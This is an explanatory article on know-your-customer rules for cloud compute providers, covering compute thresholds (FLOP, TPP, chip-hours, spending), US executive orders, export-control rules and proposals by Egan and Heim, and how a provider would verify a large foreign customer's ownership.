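# Know-Your-Customer Rules for Cloud Compute Providers and Customers Who Stay Below the Reporting Threshold

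## Rented compute and the idea of knowing the customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing require companies that rent out the chips behind modern AI to establish who their customers are, keep records about them and, in some cases, report them to a government or refuse to serve them. Banks have had similar duties for decades, but the idea is newer in computing. President Donald Trump ordered identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services in January 2021, and since 2023 researchers and companies have proposed checks aimed specifically at AI. These proposals generally set a threshold, an amount of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) below which a customer draws no special attention. Many customers stay below it because they need little compute, but others may arrange their purchases to stay there, and a provider cannot easily distinguish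 the two groups from its own bills alone.

### Renting chips

Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) lets a company rent processing, storage and networks, and run software of its choice on them, instead of buying its own machines. The customer opens an account, chooses how many machines to rent and uses them over the internet, while the compute provider houses, powers and cools the hardware. For AI work, the machines contain chips that do many simple calculations at once, most often Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Providers usually bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour. Unlike a chatbot user, who only runs a model that another company has trained, an IaaS customer decides what the chips compute, and the provider may never learn what that is.

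Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market, with 26, 19 and 16 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Those shares cover all cloud infrastructure, including web hosting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's compute from AI chips at the end of 2025. Smaller companies that rent out GPUs and little else, known as neoclouds, are growing fast from a low base. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* gives CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda as examples, and Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025) put the group's total revenue at more than $5 billion in the second quarter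 of 2025. Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it out again to customers whom the provider never meets.

Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that its rival xAI had built, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to weaker language models, advertising and recommendation systems, biology, robotics and other uses. A rule aimed at the most advanced AI therefore has to identify a few very large customers among a large number of mostly ordinary ones.

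### Why a large model needs thousands of chips

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total FLOP of a training run measures how much computation it took, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Suppose a small firm rents one machine with eight H100s for ten hours and is billed for 80 chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak in a number format common in training. If it runs at 40 percent of that speed in practice, the total is 80 × 3,600 × 4×10^14, or roughly 1.2×10^20 FLOP.

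Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8×10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The small firm would need some 330,000 working days to match it, or about 900 years of working every day. Meta used 16,384 H100s (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*), which would finish the run in a little over two months at the speed assumed here. Later runs have been larger. xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, thirteen times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

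Developers can't easily make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. The chips also need fast connections. Each chip handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must combine their results after every small step of training, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats having the chips in one place as a requirement for large training runs with the technology of the time, though developers can to some extent spread a run over several clusters. As a result, a customer training one of the largest models tends to rent thousands of connected chips for weeks, which is hard to overlook.

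### What banks have to do

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the fullest comparison between banking and compute. It lists six duties that US law, chiefly the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, places on financial institutions. When a trading company asks for an account, the bank follows its customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying identities. It must also find and verify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The bank also assesses the customer's risk. A bakery with one shop and one owner needs less attention than a firm with unexplained funds and partners in several countries, which would prompt extra enquiries, known in law as enhanced due diligence. After opening the account, the bank continues to monitor it and reports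 suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces the rules.

Banks must also report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Because this threshold is public, some customers split their dealings into smaller ones to stay below it, a practice called structuring. For more than a decade, regulators hardly enforced the reporting rule and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but Egan and Heim note that customers also became more evasive at that time.

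Banks' identity checks carry over to compute almost unchanged, because a company that rents thousands of chips has usually shown the same documents to its bank. Monitoring carries over less well. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, whereas a compute provider sees the type of chip and the hours used. Contracts and sometimes encryption keep the provider from seeing the customer's code and data, so it has much less information for judging whether an activity is suspicious.

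### From cyberattacks to frontier AI

The first American attempt to put such checks on cloud companies was an executive order aimed at foreign hackers rather than AI. Trump signed it on his last full day in office, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) connected it with a recent campaign in which hackers had infected software from SolarWinds and targeted government agencies. A foreign attacker could rent a server in the United States, use it, and move to another before officials obtained any records through legal process. *Executive Order 13984* (2021), in the Federal Register, told the Commerce Department to propose rules within 180 days requiring US providers to verify every foreign account holder and record their name, national identification number, address, means of payment, and the internet addresses and times of each access.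 The department could also restrict accounts for particular countries or persons. The order covered resellers and free trials, and it set no minimum amount of compute. Commerce did not publish its proposed rule until 29 January 2024, three years later.

Microsoft, which had built the system of more than 10,000 GPUs on which OpenAI developed GPT-4, had already made a similar proposal in May 2023. *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* proposed licences for both very capable models and the data centres behind them, and modelled its approach on banking rules. Developers would have to "know the cloud" on which their models ran, and for sensitive uses, cloud operators would have to know the customers using the models. Operators might also have to report uses of compute large enough to suggest a major training run. Microsoft was offering to help write rules for its own business, which gave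 the proposal practical weight but was also a reason for caution. Egan and Heim welcomed the company's support but warned that government would need outside expertise to avoid capture by the industry.

Egan and Heim published their own proposal in October 2023. The government would set a threshold in total FLOP, at first around the level of the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and revise it regularly. Providers would identify and verify customers above the threshold, keep records, and report those who matched a government description of high risk. A new unit in the Commerce Department would design the scheme with industry and enforce it. The United States would also seek matching rules abroad, so that customers could not avoid the scheme by moving to a provider in a laxer country. Later, an international body might align standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money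 laundering. Egan and Heim also described how the scheme could be combined with the 2021 order, with a light identity check for all IaaS customers and a thorough one for those above the threshold.

### Three purposes and three designs

Tracing cyberattackers, enforcing export controls and giving the government visibility into domestic frontier AI development require rather different customer checks, though all three can seem to justify the same one.

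An attacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon, so a rule meant to trace attackers has to cover small foreign accounts. Such a rule is useful because it gives investigators records they can use afterwards. If it has no threshold, customers also have no reason to split their purchases into smaller ones.

Export controls depend on who the customer is and which country it belongs to. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but for years Chinese companies could lawfully rent the chips they could not buy. Renting matters a good deal to these companies, which own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls to prevent circumvention through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS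 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. A provider must therefore trace a customer's ownership to its ultimate parent, and the customer may get no chips at all as a result. Egan and Heim had proposed a milder rule that would prohibit only large-scale provision to entities already on a US restricted list, unless a licence allowed it. They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese access because they thought American companies would lose market share and China would be pushed towards its own chips.

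For the government to see frontier development, providers have to check customers whom the 2021 order ignored. An American laboratory training the most capable model in the world is not a foreign person and may have broken no rule. The government would want to know that the training run is taking place, how large it is and who is responsible, but would ordinarily have no reason to stop it. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended extending checks to domestic customers at frontier scale. The same aim applies to companies that don't rent compute. Google, for example, can train on its own chips, and both papers would count such internal use.

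One threshold will not serve all of these well. A threshold at the level of GPT-4's training run would exempt nearly every ordinary business, but it would also exempt a hacker renting a server and a foreign military laboratory renting a moderate number of chips to run a model someone else trained. A threshold low enough to cover the laboratory would also cover many companies of no interest to anyone concerned with frontier AI. Egan and Heim knowingly chose the high threshold and left dangerous smaller models to other safeguards.

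### The provider as a checkpoint

All three purposes rely on a check at the compute provider. A chip exporter loses control of a chip once it ships. It cannot recall the chip or govern its use, and a buyer can combine small lots into a large cluster. A provider keeps the chip and rents out time on it, which it can stop doing, and it has to measure that time to bill for it. Egan and Heim point out that orders at the relevant scale, tens of millions of dollars, usually go through a sales team, and when chips are scarce customers have to request them in advance.

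Heim and colleagues describe the provider as an intermediary between regulators and AI companies, comparable to an airline that checks passengers' identities, keeps records and denies boarding. They give it four roles. As a securer, it protects models and data centres against theft and attack. As a record keeper, it holds information on customers and their use, which it need not pass to government unless a law or a warrant requires it. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their use of the chips fits what they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or ends access. They judged that record keeping and closing accounts were already "highly feasible" in 2024, and that identity checks on large customers probably were too. However, providers could not inspect the details of a training run or block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

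A cloud provider's position has weaknesses that a bank's does not. A single frontier developer can be among a provider's most valuable customers, which gives the provider a motive not to check it closely, and when the developer and provider are the same company, no separate party does the checking. Cutting off access also comes too late once a model has been trained, because the customer already has the model's weights, a file of numbers that Microsoft's paper called "currently trivial" to move across borders. A provider that discovers a false identity at that point can refuse the next order, whereas a bank may still find money in the account to freeze.

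## Where to set the line and what it should measure

Refusing a customer does little good once the model exists, so a provider needs to recognise an important customer early. Whether it can depends partly on what the threshold is based on. Laws and proposals have used the total FLOP of a training run, the capacity a customer can use at one time, the chip-hours it buys and the money it spends. A customer can be over the threshold by one measure and well under it by another.

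### What a threshold can count

Total FLOP is the best single guide to how capable a model is likely to be, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) = 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

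A provider usually knows neither the parameters nor the tokens. Egan and Heim favoured a FLOP threshold partly because the provider can estimate FLOP from the chip-hours it bills, but the estimate depends heavily on the number format and the share of peak speed it assumes. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek owned its chips, but if it had rented them, a provider that multiplied the hours by the chip's peak 8-bit speed would have estimated 2.0×10^25 FLOP, about six times the true figure. A provider that assumed 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed would have estimated 4.0×10^24.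 With a threshold at 10^25, only the first estimate would have led a provider to report DeepSeek.

A customer's invoice also covers all of its usage. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, points out that a customer may not have spent all its chip-hours on one training run, and suggests using the total as a first filter. That filter would flag a company that trains fifty small models as well as one that trains a single large model, so the provider would then have to ask which the customer had done.

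Capacity avoids much of this uncertainty. The provider assigns the chips, so it knows how many operations per second the customer can perform when they sign the contract, before any training has started. But capacity leaves out time. A cluster rented for a weekend counts the same as one rented for a year, so a patient customer can perform a great deal of computation on a cluster just under the limit.

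Chip-hours account for how long chips are used and need no new measurement, since providers already bill by them. But unless a customer commits to a fixed amount in advance, the provider learns that the customer has crossed the threshold only as it happens, or shortly before if it sets alerts. Chips also differ in how much computation they can do in an hour. Nvidia's B300, introduced in 2025, can perform about two and a half times as many 8-bit operations per hour as an H100. A threshold in chip-hours therefore has to name a reference chip and include a conversion table for all other chips.

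A threshold set in money needs no such table, and the customer's bank and auditors can see spending as well as the provider can, but prices change. In December 2023 Heim and Egan put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at $350 million or more, assuming $5 for each H100 hour. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, gave a median rental price of $22.58 an hour for a server with eight H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s. At that price the same run would cost about $200 million. On B300s with 8-bit arithmetic it would cost about $80 million, so the 2023 budget for one run would pay for more than four. Discounts and free credits, which providers give to customers they want to attract, distort spending figures further.

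California's legislature combined two measures in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. By the end of 2025, a developer using B300s could have exceeded the compute threshold while spending less than $100 million.

### From TPP to a training run

US export controls measure capacity in total processing performance (TPP). Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) gives the formula for a chip:

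TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is the number of bits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

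Two further rules determine which data-sheet figure to use. If a chip's TPP varies by number format, the highest value counts. The speed used must also be the one for "dense" data. Manufacturers often advertise a higher figure, because many chips run up to twice as fast when a known share of the numbers are zeros that they can skip. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and half as many at 16, so its TPP is about 15,800 in both formats.

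The November 2026 rule applies the measure to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" compute as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the cluster's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17 FLOP/s. At 40 percent of that speed, the cluster performs about 2.3×10^24 FLOP in ninety days (7.8 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP would need more than forty such clusters over the same period.

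The result depends on the number format and the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* puts the B300 at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 15,000 × 4, or 60,000, so only 200 B300s reach the limit.

| Cluster at 12,000,000 TPP | Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 760 H100s | 16-bit | 7.5×10^17 | 2.3×10^24 |
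| About 760 H100s | 8-bit | 1.5×10^18 | 4.7×10^24 |
| 200 B300s | 8-bit | 1.0×10^18 | 3.1×10^24 |
| 200 B300s | 4-bit | 3.0×10^18 | 9.3×10^24 |

(Developers often reach a smaller share of peak speed in the shorter formats, so the 8-bit and 4-bit totals are probably generous.)

Under the same TPP allowance, a customer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gets a third less computing from the newer chips, because the B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, whether or not the customer can use it. IFP argues that TPP is a misleading way to compare chip generations for this reason. Shorter formats are faster but introduce more errors, and the industry experts IFP consulted in late 2025 knew of no company that was getting the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic in training. If developers learn to do so, the same 200 chips will do three times as much work with no change in their TPP.

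TPP also doesn't account for memory. When a model generates text, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls, has a TPP of about 2,400. Nearly seven H20s have the same TPP as one H100, yet IFP considers the H20 highly competitive on price for some inference work.

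A customer just below 12,000,000 TPP could not train Llama 3.1 405B in any reasonable time, since 90 days of 16-bit work would cover only about a sixteenth of the run. But it could train DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, by dividing that run's 2.788 million chip-hours among 760 chips.

### The figures in law

The figures written into law in recent years differ in unit, and also in who has to act on them.

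| Threshold | Where it appears | Who has duties | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in training | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 to January 2025 | Developers, and US cloud providers with foreign customers | Developers report training, security measures and test results to the government; Commerce was to propose a rule making providers report foreign customers' runs |
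| 10^26 operations in training | California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers, with more duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | Publishing information about new models and reporting serious safety incidents; the larger companies also publish a safety framework |
| 10^25 FLOP in training | EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Notifying the European Commission, testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and securing the model |
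| 12,000,000 TPP | November 2026 rule | Exporters of advanced chips and data centres serving companies based in China and certain other countries | A licence requirement |

New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The New York, California and EU laws don't require cloud providers to check whether a customer is approaching the threshold. They rely on developers to count their own operations and report themselves. Only the 2023 order tied 10^26 to a know-your-customer duty for providers, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

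That order also contained two lesser-known thresholds. The first, a capacity limit, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that had very fast connections and could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The November 2026 limit is more than a hundred times lower. Officials in 2023 wanted to know about the largest clusters in the country, whereas the new rule is meant to keep useful amounts of compute from particular foreign companies. The 2023 order's second threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, a thousand times lower than for other models.

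The EU figure is a presumption. A model above 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. A badly placed threshold therefore does less harm, because officials can correct individual cases. A cloud provider deciding whether to check a customer could hardly make such exceptions, because it would have to judge a model it has never seen.

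### The case for a high line

Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because, in December 2023, it was above every known model and would cover the next generation. They calculated that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, and they counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained at close to that scale. Their earlier starting point, the level of GPT-4, was several times lower and would still have covered only a handful of models.

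With so few customers to check, the checks can be thorough and still cost little. Heim and Egan contrast this with banking, where the rules cover every customer and firms in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run can also pay to document its ownership. Checks would noticeably delay a start-up that rents eight chips for a week, and the provider would gain almost nothing from them.

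Industry watches closely for rules that reach further than the government says they will. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and said it would not affect the great majority of AI technology. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called that claim "simply incorrect". SIA's members sell chips and had an interest in the outcome, but the government announced a month later that it would not enforce the rule.

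Safety is another reason to concentrate on the largest models. New abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and models trained with less catch up later. If the government knows who is training the largest models, it has some time to study a dangerous ability before it spreads. Heim and Egan build on this by proposing to extend their restrictions beyond the listed entities once the risks were clear from the largest models. For customers below the threshold, they would ask providers to report total use by region every six months, which could reveal a sudden rise in small rentals from one country. Providers would also have to share information on customers approaching the threshold, in case one was spreading its work over several of them.

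### What a high line misses

How well that plan works depends on how long models trained with less compute take to catch up. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which built on V3 and came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. V3's training compute was about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold and a third of the EU's. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier research and failed experiments, and OpenAI has accused the company of training on its models' output, so the comparison makes DeepSeek look somewhat more efficient than it was. Even so, a government relying on either threshold would have had no reason to examine V3's training run, and it would have had only about four months between the o1 preview and R1's release to prepare.

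Better algorithms are one reason the gap can close so fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If that pace has held since October 2023, a developer in December 2026 needs about 4×10^24 FLOP to do what took 10^26 then. The plausible range runs from 6×10^23 to 1.6×10^25, so even the slowest rate implies a sixfold drop in three years. However, the estimate rests on models from 2012 to 2023 and may not describe the years since.

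Distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else has paid for. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce 800,000 worked examples and trained several smaller open models on them. One, with 32 billion parameters, did better than OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Alibaba had originally trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token, and DeepSeek's additional training was tiny by comparison. No plausible way of counting the student model's own training would bring it near 10^25. The EU's law does count compute spent on generating synthetic training data, but that is small compared with the compute used to train the model that generates it.

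Reinforcement learning raises a different problem. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. This used to be a small finishing step, but xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, as being on the same scale as the initial training. California's law explicitly counts this compute towards its 10^26 threshold, which the 2023 order had left unclear. Providers still have difficulty recognising it, because most of the work is the model generating text, which from outside resembles ordinary use of a finished model. The work is also easier to divide among separate clusters than the initial training.

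Running a model falls outside a training threshold. Egan and Heim set it aside in 2023, when the compute spent on each answer mattered less than it does now. Models that reason at length do better on hard problems with more compute, and a customer with a downloaded model can run thousands of copies without training anything. V3 needs about 7.4×10^10 FLOP for each token it generates, or two per active parameter. The 760 H100s permitted under the November 2026 limit, working at 5 percent of their 8-bit peak, could produce about a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text, every second. Chips used this way at least count toward a capacity threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists both training and running advanced models among the activities the rule is meant to restrict.

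Some dangerous models are small. Egan and Heim acknowledge that less advanced systems already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, citing a drug-discovery experiment published in 2022. A small company reversed the goal of software it used to avoid toxic molecules, and in under six hours the software proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Such a job would fall below any threshold on rented compute. The 2023 order tried to cover at least the larger biological models by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for them, which ESM3, a protein model from 2024 that took about 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded. This lower threshold was workable because it applied to one narrow kind of model. If it applied to all cloud customers, it would cover anyone who rented about $200,000 of H200 time, and a provider cannot tell from its bills which customers work on proteins.

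### Revising the number

The regular reviews that Egan and Heim proposed could lower or raise the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while better regulation or a society better able to cope with AI would be a reason to raise it.

The reviewers would first have to decide what the threshold is for. If it is meant to single out the few largest developers, it has to rise, because 10^26 FLOP exceeded the training compute of every known model in 2023 and Grok 4 has since passed it by a factor of five. If it is meant to cover any model with the abilities that worried officials in 2023, it has to fall to around 4×10^24 FLOP, on Epoch AI's estimate. That is about $8 million of H200 time at IFP's prices. Many companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers could spend that much, so the argument that checks are cheap because they affect so few customers would no longer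 hold. Regular review cannot make one threshold serve both purposes, so a scheme with both aims needs two thresholds, with much lighter duties at the lower one.

How a threshold gets updated also matters. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without reopening the AI Act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update its figures, but Trump revoked it before the department had completed a revision. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried a threshold that would move automatically. The rule controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, but exempted any less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. This saved officials from guarding something that was already public, but it also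 meant that every strong open release would have loosened the controls, whatever the risk.

The United States has faced this problem before with supercomputers. In the 1990s it began limiting computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and ordinary machines kept catching up with the limit. For a group of countries that included China and Russia, the government set the limit at 85,000 in January 2001 and raised it to 190,000 a year later. Eventually it replaced the formula for measuring speed. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an interagency group concluded that the old formula had not kept up with changes in computer design. It gave similar scores to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised machines of much greater military value, so moving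 the limit could not separate them.

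## How a provider would establish who a large customer is

Wherever a government sets the threshold, a provider has to find out who is behind any order above it. Suppose a company in Singapore asks an American provider for 8,000 H200 chips for four months to train a language model. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform about 3.3×10^25 FLOP, which is above outside estimates of GPT-4's training run and so above the threshold that Egan and Heim first proposed. At IFP's 2025 rental price, the order would cost about $65 million. The founder owns 40 percent of the company, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns 35 percent, and a dozen investors share the rest. The company also plans to let a university laboratory use some of the chips.

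Two published designs describe what the provider would do next. Egan and Heim list possible requirements, adapted from banking, that would apply only to customers above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would apply its customer identification program (CIP) to foreign customers of every size, including those on free trials.

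### What the applicant hands over

| | Egan and Heim's list | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | American and foreign customers above the threshold | Foreign customers of any size, and American ones with a foreign beneficial owner |
| The company | Name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number, founding documents | All names it trades under, principal place of business, country of incorporation, places from which it will use the service |
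| The people | Directors, board members, senior managers and beneficial owners; for key personnel and owners also aliases, birth details, nationality, home address and identity number | Beneficial owners, with name, address and contact details |
| The money | Source of funding, where unclear | Means and source of payment, such as card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet |
| Use of the chips | Outline of the purpose; details of any subletting | Internet addresses used for access, with dates and times |

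Egan and Heim's fields resemble a bank's file on a corporate client, with added fields for what the customer will use the compute for and whether it will sublet any. The Singapore company would have to describe its training project and mention the university laboratory, and the provider could then ask about the laboratory. A provider cannot easily confirm a stated purpose, but it can compare later usage with the statement and ask questions if they differ.

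The fields in the 2024 proposed rule are better suited to tracing an account after an attack. The 2021 order called for national identification numbers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security left them out because it judged that verifying them would be too burdensome and was not needed to establish identity. The Customer Identification Program includes no question about the customer's purpose. However, another part of the rule would require a provider to report a foreign customer if it had "knowledge" that the customer's order could result in a large model useful for cyberattacks. The definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of the facts, so a provider that rented out 8,000 chips without asking what they were for would be taking a legal risk.

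### Who counts as foreign, and who counts as an owner

Under the 2024 proposed rule, the provider must determine whether the applicant and all its beneficial owners are "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. If they all are, the identification rules no longer apply to the account, but the provider must use "reasonable due diligence" before accepting a claim to be American. The Singapore company is plainly foreign. If the same founder had moved to California and set up the company in Delaware, with no foreign owner large enough to count as a beneficial owner, the provider could have stopped after confirming this, even though the chips and the model would be the same. Egan and Heim's check would apply in both cases.

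Both designs define a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The founder qualifies, and the small investors do not. The holding company is not an individual, so the provider has to find out who owns it. A sole owner of the holding company indirectly owns 35 percent of the applicant and counts as a beneficial owner. If two people own the holding company equally, each has 17.5 percent of the applicant, and neither counts unless they also exercise substantial control. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers ownership or control held "directly or indirectly". The 2024 proposed rule omits those words, and the Bureau asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

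Export controls also require a provider to identify the customer's ultimate parent, because the location of the parent's headquarters can bring the customer under the November 2026 rule. A large Chinese company may have no shareholder with 25 percent, so its Singapore subsidiary could truthfully report that no individual meets the ownership test and still fall under the rule. The US government treats chip shipments the same way. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the licence requirement covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever the subsidiaries operate. A Chinese citizen who founds and runs an independent company in Singapore is a foreign beneficial owner, but the founder's nationality alone does not make the company Chinese-headquartered.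 A provider that records only individual owners, or only parent companies, will therefore miss information that one of the rules requires.

### Verification, lists and warning signs

Egan and Heim would have the provider compare the applicant's answers with government registers at home and abroad. In this case, staff could obtain the company's entry from the Singapore register themselves and check its number, address and directors. The holding company would be harder to check because they might be unable to look up its owners.

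The 2024 proposed rule lets the provider choose its method, as long as it can form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity before the account opens. A provider that relies on documents must specify which ones it accepts and how its staff establish that they are valid. It can also use other methods. Banks, under a similar rule, may contact the customer, consult public databases or ask another bank for a reference. If doubts remain about a company, the provider must seek more information about the people who control it or sign for it. The provider's written program must also state when it will refuse or close an account, what limited access a customer may have while checks continue, and how a genuine customer who fails the check can seek redress. The Bureau estimated that identification, verification and record keeping would take an employee twenty minutes on average, which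 is realistic for a small account but not for a $65 million order from a company with an offshore shareholder.

Egan and Heim propose that the provider also screen the names it has collected. Their list of customers to look for includes the Treasury's specially designated nationals, with whom Americans generally may not do business, and those on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. It also includes other organisations barred from buying advanced AI chips, and customers from countries that the Financial Action Task Force considers high-risk, which in August 2023 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Screening by name alone misses a subsidiary that trades under a different name. The Commerce Department adopted a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but its Bureau of Industry and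 Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 and could extend the suspension.

Other warning signs require judgement. Egan and Heim suggest checking whether the company, its owners or its board have significant ties to a country of concern, whether its managers are currently affiliated with research institutions there, and whether large amounts of data flow to or from that country. Unclear funding is another sign, and the provider could require the customer to explain it or lose access. For the Singapore company, the provider would ask where the holding company's money came from. Some of these signs would flag many harmless customers. Research affiliations are common in AI. The list also includes requests for much more compute than current leading models need, which frontier developers make each time they scale up. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a match leads to a report to government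 but no automatic refusal, so a false alarm does less harm than it would under a ban.

### Who decides, and what stays on file

In both designs, the provider decides most cases. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who broke the rules. If the Singapore company matched the high-risk profile only because of its unexplained shareholder, it might still get its chips while officials investigated.

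Under the 2024 proposed rule, the Commerce Department would supervise the provider's identification procedure, and the provider would handle individual applications. The department could demand a copy of the written program within ten days, order improvements and request an audit. Every year, each provider would certify that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also submit the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers and a description of the tools it used to detect attacks and large training runs. For each foreign account whose holder it had failed to identify, it would have to report the opening date, a timetable for resolving the matter, a date for closing the account and the steps it was taking to stop the customer from opening a new one.

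The provider would keep the following for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it: the customer's details, a copy or description of the documents, the results of its checks and an explanation of any discrepancy. Egan and Heim would also require providers to keep records, including those of refusals, but don't say for how long. The Bureau chose two years with cyberattack investigations in mind, which may be too short for AI training. If the Singapore company closed its account after its four months, the provider could delete the file two years later, when the model might still be in use.

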